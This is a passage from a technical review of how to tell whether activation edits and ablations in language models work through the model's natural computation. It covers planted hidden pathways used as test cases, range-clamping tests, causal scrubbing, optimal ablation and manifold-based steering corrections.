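When the output is the network's answer, Algorithm 1 misclassifies both edits. It classifies the edit that worked through the silent unit as harmless and the one that didn't as harmful. The second error comes from the class-B state [0, 0, 1, 1], where the extra 0.5 raises h₄ to 1.5 and activates u₁. When the output is the sum, the result depends on the tolerance. The algorithm classifies both edits as harmful below 0.25, both correctly between 0.25 and 0.5, and both as harmless from 0.5 upwards.

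Adding v to other states shows its effect there, which may differ from its effect in the edited state. Grant and colleagues warn that the algorithm only approximates harmlessness and may fail, particularly where an edit's effect depends on the context.

Nadaf (2026) describes a simpler rule in *reward-lens*, software for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. A function measures how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if it goes in a direction where natural activations vary little. The function labels distant patches harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. But a correct patch should also have a large effect. Both edits in the toy network are off the manifold and changed the answer, so a distance threshold low enough to catch them would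 label both pernicious.

### Planting pathways whose effects are known

Nobody knows in advance which successful edits to a real language model depend on a hidden pathway, so there have been no known answers to check these tests against. Liu and Chen created cases with known answers by adding their own pathways to pretrained models. These pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the researchers checked that adding them changed none of the models' ordinary decisions. When an edit activates a pathway, they can calculate exactly how much that pathway contributes.

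The experiments used four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task the answer depends on gender, and in the other the model must choose the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural subject. Each configuration combined a model, a task, a place to edit, a type of pathway and the layer containing that pathway, which was two or four layers after the edit. The main experiments covered 72 configurations of GPT-2 with 100,800 edits, and 816 configurations of the larger models with over 1.2 million edits. Some configurations had no added pathway.

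The pathways belong to four families:

- Silent pathways use units that are never active on natural prompts, like u₃ in the toy network.
- Hijack pathways use neurons that are active on natural prompts, but drive them outside their usual range.
- Distributed pathways also work through naturally active neurons, with the signal spread across them.
- In-range pathways respond to an unnatural combination of activity in which every single unit stays within its natural range.

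The edits included full activation patches, mean-difference vectors, directions found by DAS, and DAS directions mixed with random ones. Liu and Chen call an edit pathway-dominated if the added pathway supplies more than half of the decision margin (the logit difference between the two possible answers), whether or not the edit succeeds. They call an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the predicted answer through an added pathway.

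### Clamping units to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own test, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the edit and needs no knowledge of where a pathway is. It has four steps:

1. Record the usual range of each later unit over natural runs, separately for each answer. Quantiles set the ends of the range, so a few extreme runs don't stretch it.
2. Run the model with the edit and note its answer and decision margin.
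3. Repeat the edited run, but clamp every later unit to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer.
4. Divide the margin lost through clamping by the median margin of natural runs.

A score of 0 means the decision didn't depend on out-of-range activity. A score of 1 means out-of-range activity contributed an amount equal to the total margin in a typical natural run.

The test gives the right results on the toy network if we treat the sum of the three units as the margin. On natural class-A inputs, u₁ lies between 0 and 0.25, u₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, and u₃ is always 0. The median margin is 0.375. In the edited state with −0.5, the units are (0, 0, 0.5), so clamping sets u₃ to 0 and removes the whole margin of 0.5. The score is 0.5/0.375 ≈ 1.33. In the state with +0.5, the units are (0.25, 0, 0). All three are within their natural ranges, so clamping changes nothing and the score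 is 0.

Clamping units one at a time can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the two-unit network's state (3, 0), both values lie between 0 and 3, as they do on natural inputs, so clamping would leave the state and its output of 23 unchanged. Two variants of the test therefore project the later activations onto an estimate of the natural manifold. In this example, the projection moves the state to (1.5, 1.5), the nearest point on the line h₁ = h₂, where the output is 1.5. This removes the spurious 20, but it also halves the legitimate contribution of h₁ from 3 to 1.5, so the test overstates how much the output depended on the unnatural part.

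Another variant silences only units that are never active on natural prompts. Liu and Chen also tested a measure that uses no clamping, the distance between the later activations and natural ones that go with the same answer.

### Reading an AUROC

Liu and Chen compare these measures by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains this as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Here the "disease" is reliance on an added pathway. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

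Suppose that two wrong-mechanism successes lie at distances 2 and 4 from the manifold, and three genuine successes lie at 3, 5 and 6. The wrong-mechanism success is farther away in only one of the six pairs that take one success from each group (4 against 3), so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17. Distance does carry information in this example, but the wrong-mechanism successes tend to be closer to the manifold. In medicine, according to *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, a value below 0.5 can mean that the analyst set the software to treat high results as signs of disease when low results are.

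### Distance fails among the successful edits

On the gender task, both nearest-neighbour distance and local-PCA distance at the edited site had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to the natural states than the genuine successes. On subject–verb agreement, the values were between 0.20 and 0.47 in GPT-2 and Qwen, and near chance in the two Pythia models. The table shows the gender results for Qwen2.5-7B.

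| Pathway | Local-PCA distance at the site | Algorithm 1 | Distance in later layers | Clamping to ranges | Projection onto local manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hijack | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Distributed | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| In-range | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Site distance fails only when the comparison is limited to successful edits. When Liu and Chen also included failed edits and looked for pathway-dominated edits, local-PCA distance had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.80 on this same task and model, and was above chance in every model and family. They suggest that an added pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger edit. The pathways are strong enough for this. Most change the logit difference by 3 for each natural standard deviation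 of overshoot, or by 6 for an overshoot of two standard deviations. The reversal therefore depends partly on the chosen pathway strength, and a weaker pathway might need a larger edit to produce a success.

A researcher could reverse the measure and treat short distances as suspicious, which would turn 0.21 into 0.79. But this would hardly help on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, where the values were near 0.5. On a new task without an answer key, the researcher wouldn't know which direction to use.

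Mahalanobis distance and Algorithm 1 did better only in some cases. Among successful edits, Algorithm 1's scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, and for in-range pathways they exceeded chance in only two of the eight combinations of model and task. These results also count against Nadaf's rule. Every edit compared had a large enough effect to change the answer, so effect size helps little and the label depends mainly on distance.

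Clamping units to their ranges scored 0.82 to 1.00 among successful edits for the silent, hijack and distributed families in all four models. Distance in the later layers scored only 0.57 to 0.94 for the same families, so testing whether the decision depends on unusual activity adds something beyond detecting that activity. Silencing only the never-active units worked for the silent family but scored between 0.51 and 0.77 for the hijack and distributed families.

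These high figures are less impressive than they look, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because they designed those three families to be visible to a test of single units. On the harder in-range family, clamping fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.94 for subject–verb agreement but only 0.54 for gender. Projecting onto the local manifold sometimes helped, reaching 0.83 to 0.85 on the smaller Pythia model and 0.85 on agreement in Qwen. No measure was reliably better than chance on the gender task in Qwen, although only 6 of the 24 configurations there had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

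The figures are averages over configurations. Liu and Chen also converted scores to ranks within each configuration and then pooled the edits. On this measure, clamping reached only 0.68 to 0.77 for the three visible families on GPT-2's gender task. Using ranks probably understates the test's accuracy, because the same rank can mean different things in a configuration with many wrong-mechanism successes and in one with few.

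Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, with the same code and random seed, reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853. The AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51 for Algorithm 1 and from 0.86 to 0.76 for clamping. Differences of a few hundredths between measures therefore mean little, but the gap between clamping and site distance remained wide.

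### What trained edits do when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained pathways to see whether DAS would use them. The table gives the share of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated, with ranges covering the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Model | Gender | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
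| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, DAS nearly always used the shortcut, and in-range pathways dominated only 6% to 25% of its successes. On the agreement task, it rarely used the shortcut in GPT-2, which Liu and Chen attribute to a strong natural signal, but used it more often in the larger models.

This problem can occur even when DAS is trained on a model without a pathway. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the unmodified models, then added the pathways and applied the learned directions with some overshoot. On the gender task, between 31% and 77% of the successes were pathway-dominated for the three visible families. With silent pathways in GPT-2, these directions succeeded on 39% of examples, compared with 91% for DAS trained with the pathways present. A researcher who chose the version with the higher success rate would have picked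 the one that relied more on the pathway.

Liu and Chen reproduced the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, in a setting where the correct answer was known. They barred DAS from the 32 directions in which activations at the edited site varied most, and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model, so it could not use most of the genuine signal. On the gender task, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples for the three visible families, averaged over configurations. All of these successes were pathway-dominated in GPT-2 and nearly all in Qwen, compared with 76% to 89% in the smaller Pythia model and 92% to 98% in the larger one. On the agreement task, only 20% to 51% of successes in the Pythia models were pathway-dominated, probably because the signal for that task extends beyond the excluded directions.

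### A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers

Liu and Chen then added a penalty to DAS's objective for the distance between the later layers' activations and those of natural runs with the intended answer. They tried this only on GPT-2. The results for the gender task are below, where "through the pathway" means the pathway-dominated share of successes.

| Search and pathway | Success, no penalty | Through the pathway | Success with penalty | Through the pathway |
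|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, silent | 98.0% | 98.5% | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| Unrestricted, hijack | 94.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 4.7% |
| Unrestricted, distributed | 96.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 4.5% |
| Restricted, silent | 52.5% | 100% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Restricted, hijack | 66.0% | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Restricted, distributed | 34.5% | 100% | 30.0% | 92.3% |

In the unrestricted search, the penalty lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 percentage points and almost eliminated reliance on the pathway. With the penalty, more than 80% of all edits reached the intended answer mainly through the model's own computation, so a good direction had been available even without the penalty.

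The restricted search had no such alternative. The penalty lowered its success rate, but nearly all the remaining successes still went through the pathway. A researcher can't assume that the penalty makes a success in a restricted subspace trustworthy.

The experiment favours the penalty in one respect, because the added pathways act through exactly the activations the penalty measures. In the unrestricted search, the experiment also doesn't test whether the penalty stops DAS from relying on in-range pathways, because DAS didn't rely on them in these runs even without the penalty.

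### Edits to unmodified models

The planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur in unaltered models. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the four original models, adding the task with Mary and John for all but the smaller Pythia model. They counted the successful edits with a score above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin.

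Few standard edits met this criterion. For full patches, mean-difference vectors, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and zero in Qwen. Distance at the edited site was almost unrelated to the score, with average rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.21.

This result is reassuring only to the extent that the test can detect pathways. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The test flagged 80% to 94% of the successes that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. If a tenth of the standard successes had depended on pathways of the first three kinds as strong as the planted ones, the test should have flagged about 8% or more of them. It flagged 0.8%, so that is unlikely. But even if every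 standard success had depended on an in-range pathway, the test might have flagged only 2.6% of them or none, so the low figure is almost no evidence against in-range pathways.

The threshold could also miss a pathway of a kind the test can detect, if the pathway is weak. Out-of-range activity that contributes half a typical margin scores only 0.5, but it could still determine the outcome when the margin is small.

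Restricted DAS gave a less uniform result. When the search excluded only the most variable direction and the usual DAS direction, it succeeded 2,232 times in the larger Pythia model across the three tasks, and the test flagged none of these successes. Liu and Chen infer that the genuine signal is spread over more directions than the search excluded. If so, a success outside the main directions does not by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

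Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, the test flagged 49 of 154 restricted successes (32%) when the search excluded one main direction, 47 of 155 (30%) when it excluded four, and only 2 of 55 when it excluded 32. On the gender task, the corresponding counts were 10 of 71, 8 of 69 and 3 of 3. With one or four directions excluded, all the flagged cases came from edits at the last token in layer 20, where the test flagged only 2 of 808 successes from ordinary DAS and none from full patches. The restricted search succeeded on only 6% of the agreement examples in those two settings, so the flagged edits amount to about 2% of the agreement examples it tried.

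In some of these edits, out-of-range activity contributed about six times the typical margin. None of the edits depended on normally silent units, so they seem to have pushed ordinary neurons outside their range, as the hijack pathways do. The edits also lay 2.5 to 7 times farther from the manifold than full patches at the same place, but this is weaker evidence because a full patch inserts a complete natural activation and so tends to stay close to the manifold. About two thirds of the flagged edits also scored above 1 with one projection variant, and about half did with the other.

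Liu and Chen call these edits candidates because an unmodified model has no answer key. Clamping can itself cause later layers to compensate, as in the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues found, so the lost margin may overstate how much the decision depended on the clamped units. The estimated ranges are also uncertain because they come from the same templated prompts that the researchers edited. A wider sample of text might show that the neurons do reach the out-of-range values naturally.

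The test clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second MLP layer. It also requires a set of natural runs with the same answer to define the ranges. Such runs are easy to collect when a model chooses between two verb forms, but much harder to collect when it writes a paragraph.

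## Keeping edits near the manifold, and what that changes

Liu and Chen's clamping test checks for unnatural activity that an edit has caused. Other researchers try to make edits that cause less of it, either by choosing substitutes more carefully or by moving the edited state towards natural states. Both approaches change the edit itself, so they can also change what the score estimates.

### Resampling only what the hypothesis allows

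Ordinary resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one from a random input, regardless of what the researcher thinks the component does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, uses the researcher's hypothesis about the network to decide which inputs may supply the replacement. The hypothesis is a small diagram of a calculation, with each step mapped to the part of the network that supposedly performs it.

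In one example, part A of a network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D outputs whether either check succeeded. The hypothesis treats the third number as irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation may therefore come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. B's activation may not come from that run, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

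The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each step that is important under the hypothesis, it draws a random input that gives this step the same value, then does the same for the steps that feed into it. Everything else gets activations from inputs drawn without restriction. The algorithm makes all these swaps in the same run, and the score compares the network's average performance with and without them. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same.

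Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero and mean ablation because it better tests what researchers usually mean when they call a module unimportant, which is that its output carries no information relevant to the task. Zero and mean ablation come closer to testing whether the network would work equally well with the module deleted. They also take the network off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way, remove variation that later layers may rely on, and can affect performance unpredictably. For example, inserting a module's mean might raise every numerical answer by 2. The ablation would then look helpful on data where the network's answers are usually too low and harmful where they are usually too high, even if the module carries no relevant information. Resampling inserts a random natural activation, which keeps the module's usual range and spread and loses only the connection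 with the current input.

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested adding edits that should change the network's behaviour, as tests based on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) do. A team member replied that such edits might take the network so far off its distribution that a correct explanation of how it normally works would fail the test.

Resampling can cause the same failure. In the two-unit network, the hypothesis that h₁ carries x to the output and h₂ doesn't matter is correct for every natural input. Causal scrubbing tests it by drawing h₂ from a random input, which raises the average output from 1.5 to 4, so the hypothesis fails. A second hypothesis, that both units carry x and the output depends on both, passes perfectly because its substitutes all come from inputs with the same x. The first hypothesis fails only because of what the network does in states such as (3,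 0), which no input produces.

Scrubbing a large network can mix far more inputs than this. Redwood Research tested several hypotheses about a small transformer that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced, and testing the most detailed one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Each hypothesis was scored by how much of the network's performance it recovered, where 100% is the intact network's loss and 0% is its loss when the correct labels are shuffled. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%, compared with 84% and 88% for less detailed versions. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, a first hypothesis recovered 35% and a revised one 86%. The missing share could come from gaps in the hypothesis or from the strange mixture of inputs. A member of the team later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what these percentages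 meant.

Causal scrubbing can also pass a false hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the method can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A hypothesis that leaves out the parts that normally oppose the right answer may also score too well. The method also needs other inputs that match the hypothesis, and these may not exist. For example, Redwood Research points out that web text probably contains only one sequence with a particular first name and surname at six given positions.

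### The least disruptive constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which an ablation can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information that the component was carrying about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may conflict with the rest of the state. Only deletion tells a researcher how much the component's information mattered, so they look for the constant that does the least damage:

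a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))].

M(X) is the network's normal prediction, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how much the two differ.

No substitute that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. The loss from resample ablation, for example, is an average of the losses from many constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from a*, the best constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation use substitutes that, like a*, carry no information about the input, so any loss beyond that from a* must come from spoofing.

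In GPT-2 small, this extra loss was most of the total. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP layers on the task with Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They also ranked the components by importance under different ablation methods and compared these rankings with the one produced by a more careful substitute, a value taken from the same prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

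There is no formula for a*, so researchers search for it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the benchmark for circuit-finding methods, describes a search that starts from the component's mean, runs for up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if the loss on separate data no longer improves. The search may not find the best constant, in which case the measured loss is higher than the true minimum.

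Optimal ablation limits disruption but doesn't necessarily keep the state natural. In the two-unit network, fixing h₂ at any value of 2 or more leaves all four outputs unchanged, so the method correctly gives h₂ an effect of 0, but its objective doesn't favor 2 over 1,000. In a larger network, the best constant might even achieve low loss by activating a dormant pathway that compensates for the missing component, and the loss alone wouldn't reveal this. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every possible value may convey information to later layers. The result also depends on the data. If 95% of the test sentences need a singular verb, a constant that signals "singular" will cause little loss, even if the component normally determines the right form for each sentence.

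### Training edits to land near natural states

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally trains an edit only to produce the right output. Grant and colleagues add a second objective, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which rewards edits for resembling natural states. Suppose that an edit should leave the network representing the value u for one variable and w for another. The researcher collects natural states from inputs that really have both values, and averages them to get a target h_CL. For the edited state ĥ, the loss is

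½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL),

where the first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adds this to the usual DAS loss, multiplied by a weight ε that the researcher chooses.

Grant and colleagues tried it on the Llama-based model in which they had already measured the divergence of Boundless DAS. Small values of ε moved the edited states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. Large values would put more weight on resemblance than on the output. The original dataset contained few inputs with exactly the required values, so they generated new inputs to supply the targets.

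They also tested a modified CL loss that applies only to the directions carrying the variables. They made artificial activations with two meaningful numbers and 16 noise dimensions, trained a small network to sort them into ten classes, and then searched for the relevant directions using either the usual DAS loss or the modified CL loss alone. The table gives the results on classes not used in the search.

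| Training objective | Divergence (earth mover's distance) | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

Divergence fell by almost 80%, while accuracy had little room to improve. A harder test used two groups of four classes, one closely spaced and one widely spaced, with a separate network for each. Directions learned on one group worked better on the other when they were trained with the CL loss. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence in training was associated with lower accuracy on the new group and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

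The slope of that relationship was −0.34, so reducing divergence by 0.025, as in the table, corresponds to an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs also combined three training objectives, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the objectives. It doesn't show that divergence caused the errors.

The target can also be a problem, because an average of natural states may not behave like any of them. The toy network with four numbers assigns the average of its two class-A states to class B, so an edit that matched this target perfectly would give the wrong answer. Grant and colleagues add that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Liu and Chen's results support this, because the successes that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Their own penalty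 applies to later layers instead of the edited state.

### Moving a steered state back

The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues can correct an edit after the researcher has made it. During training, the model sees mixtures of a natural activation z₀ and random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε,

and learns to recover the activation. To correct a steered state, the researcher rescales it, mixes it with noise at t = 0.5, and lets the model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides some of the detail in the steered state, and the model fills this in with what it has learned about natural activations. More noise gives a stronger correction but keeps less of the intended edit.

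Luo and colleagues applied this to steering with 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model judged how fluent the text was and how clearly it expressed the feature's description. At the same fluency, text generated with the correction expressed the concept more strongly. The correction also improved steering towards three personality traits. With the "evil" vector, a steering strength of 3 with the correction gave the same fluency as a strength of 2 without it, although that fluency was only 34 out of 100. For steering towards positive sentiment, the correction helped most when the added vector was at least as long as an average activation.

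These results show that the correction improves steered text. The judge evaluated only the text, so the results can't establish that the corrected states work through the mechanism that ordinary prompts use.

The correction also changes activations that were never edited. When Luo and colleagues put unedited activations through the same procedure, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, or by 0.086 in the instruction-tuned version. Reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder raised the loss more, by 0.198 and 0.222. They also measured how closely generated activations matched real ones using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two samples. In the smaller Llama model, their best result was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations and 1.99 for autoencoder reconstructions. In the larger one, the figures were 5.93, 2.60 and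 6.91, so the generated activations were still well short of matching real ones.

The diffusion model also handles each token's activation separately, so it can't detect the mismatch when a patch puts a vector from the Louvre prompt among vectors from the Colosseum prompt.

### Steering along a curve

A straight path between two natural states can leave the manifold even if both ends are on it. Suppose a network represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is not near any day, because it is only 0.22 from the centre. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

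Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's average output probabilities for each answer, then checked whether answers far apart on one curve were also far apart on the other. The table shows how strongly distances along the output curve correlate with distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

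| Answers | Along the activation curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations come from unedited runs. To get causal evidence, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved steadily from one day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. They also searched for edits that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve, and the resulting activations traced the curve they had fitted to natural activations.

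They measure how unnatural a path is by its energy, the total distance between its outputs and the natural output curve. Low energy means the outputs resemble normal ones, but the computation that produced them may still be abnormal. The method also needs answers with a known order, so that the researcher can label the averages and connect them in that order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes the need for labels by learning the surface with an autoencoder, but it uses the same measure of naturalness.

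Following a curve can also preserve properties the researcher didn't mean to change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. They then tried to move the predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. A straight path, aimed at the average state for a mean of 700 and stopped halfway, made the predictions much too spread out. A curve through the states for intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

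However, the same experiment shows that a fitted curve can omit states that the network does enter. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the unedited model's predictions were widely spread for a while before settling. The fitted curve contains only states from lists with a constant mean, so by that standard, these natural states count as unnatural.

Other methods don't require the researcher to know the order of the states. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) learn a set of curved coordinates from examples of two kinds of behaviour, move the activation in those coordinates, and convert it back. They then add the residual, the part of the original activation that the coordinates didn't capture. This preserves details of the prompt, but the residual was computed at the old position and may not fit the new one. When the curvature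 of artificial data was set high, the method strayed about a third as far from the data as straight steering did.

Curved paths also appear in a method that was not meant to stay on the manifold. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to move activations in several small steps, each of which depends on the state reached so far. They trained it only to make the language model produce the desired text and to keep the edits for different concepts distinct. On a benchmark that rates concept, instruction-following and fluency together on a scale from 0 to 2, the method scored 1.015 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on concepts not used in training. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.762. With one step instead of three, the method's score fell to 0.837. With a 9-billion-parameter model, its advantage over prompting was small (1.113 to 1.091).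 Good steering and curved paths therefore do not show that the states along the way are natural.

### What a score measures after projection

Moving an edited state back to the manifold also changes parts of it that the researcher didn't choose to edit, as with the projection variants of Liu and Chen's test. In the two-unit network at x = 2, setting h₂ to 0 gives (2, 0) and raises the output from 2 to 12. Projection then moves the state to (1, 1), the nearest natural state, where the output is 1. The output ends up 1 lower than before the edit only because h₁ moved.

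If F is the part of the network after the edit, h the natural state, h̃ the edited state and P the projection, the new score is

F(P(h̃)) − F(h) = [F(h̃) − F(h)] + [F(P(h̃)) − F(h̃)].

The first bracket is the effect of the original edit and the second is the effect of the correction. Here they are +10 and −11, which add up to −1.

The table shows the average results over the four inputs when the researcher sets either unit to 0 and then moves the state to the nearest point on the line h₁ = h₂.

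| Unit set to 0 | Average change without projection | Average change with projection |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| h₂ | +7.5 | −0.75 |

Without projection, the score for h₁ is correct, since h₁ supplies the whole output, but the score for h₂ is badly misleading about natural inputs. With projection, the two units receive the same score, although only h₁ affects the output on natural inputs, because the projected score measures h₂ together with whatever changes along with it. For the same reason, conditional Shapley values share credit between features that always occur together.

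The result also depends on which parts of the state the correction may change. At x = 2, keeping h₂ at 0 and changing only h₁ gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. Keeping h₁ at 2 and changing only h₂ gives (2, 2), which undoes the edit. Changing both gives an output of 1. All three corrected states are natural, so the researcher needs another criterion to choose which score to report.

Weaker correlations have the same effect to a smaller degree. Suppose that the output is a·h₁ + b·h₂, that both units have the same spread, and that their correlation is ρ. Raising h₁ by 1 and leaving h₂ alone changes the output by a. If h₂ also moves to the value that would be expected alongside the new h₁, the output changes by

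a + ρb.

With a = 0, b = 1 and ρ = 0.8, a unit that has no effect of its own gets a score of 0.8. A similar problem can arise in a language model, because polite text also tends to be formal. If a researcher steers the model towards politeness and then projects the state onto the manifold, formality may rise too, and the researcher can't tell from the change in the output which of the two caused it.

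The estimated manifold also depends on the data used to estimate it. Suppose a researcher studying the two-unit network never collected a run with x = 3 and had only the states (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Projecting to the nearest of these would move the natural state (3, 3) to (2, 2) and lower the output from 3 to 2, even without an edit.

Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion model on activations from web pages, using at most the first 2,048 tokens of each. Unusual prompts, such as those written to get around a model's safety training, may produce states with few close neighbours in that sample. Projection could replace such a state with a more ordinary one and remove the behaviour that a researcher wanted to study. Researchers can partly check for this by projecting unedited states from the prompts under study and measuring how much the output changes. A large change shows that projection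 alters states those prompts produce, but a small change doesn't show what projection will do to an edited state.
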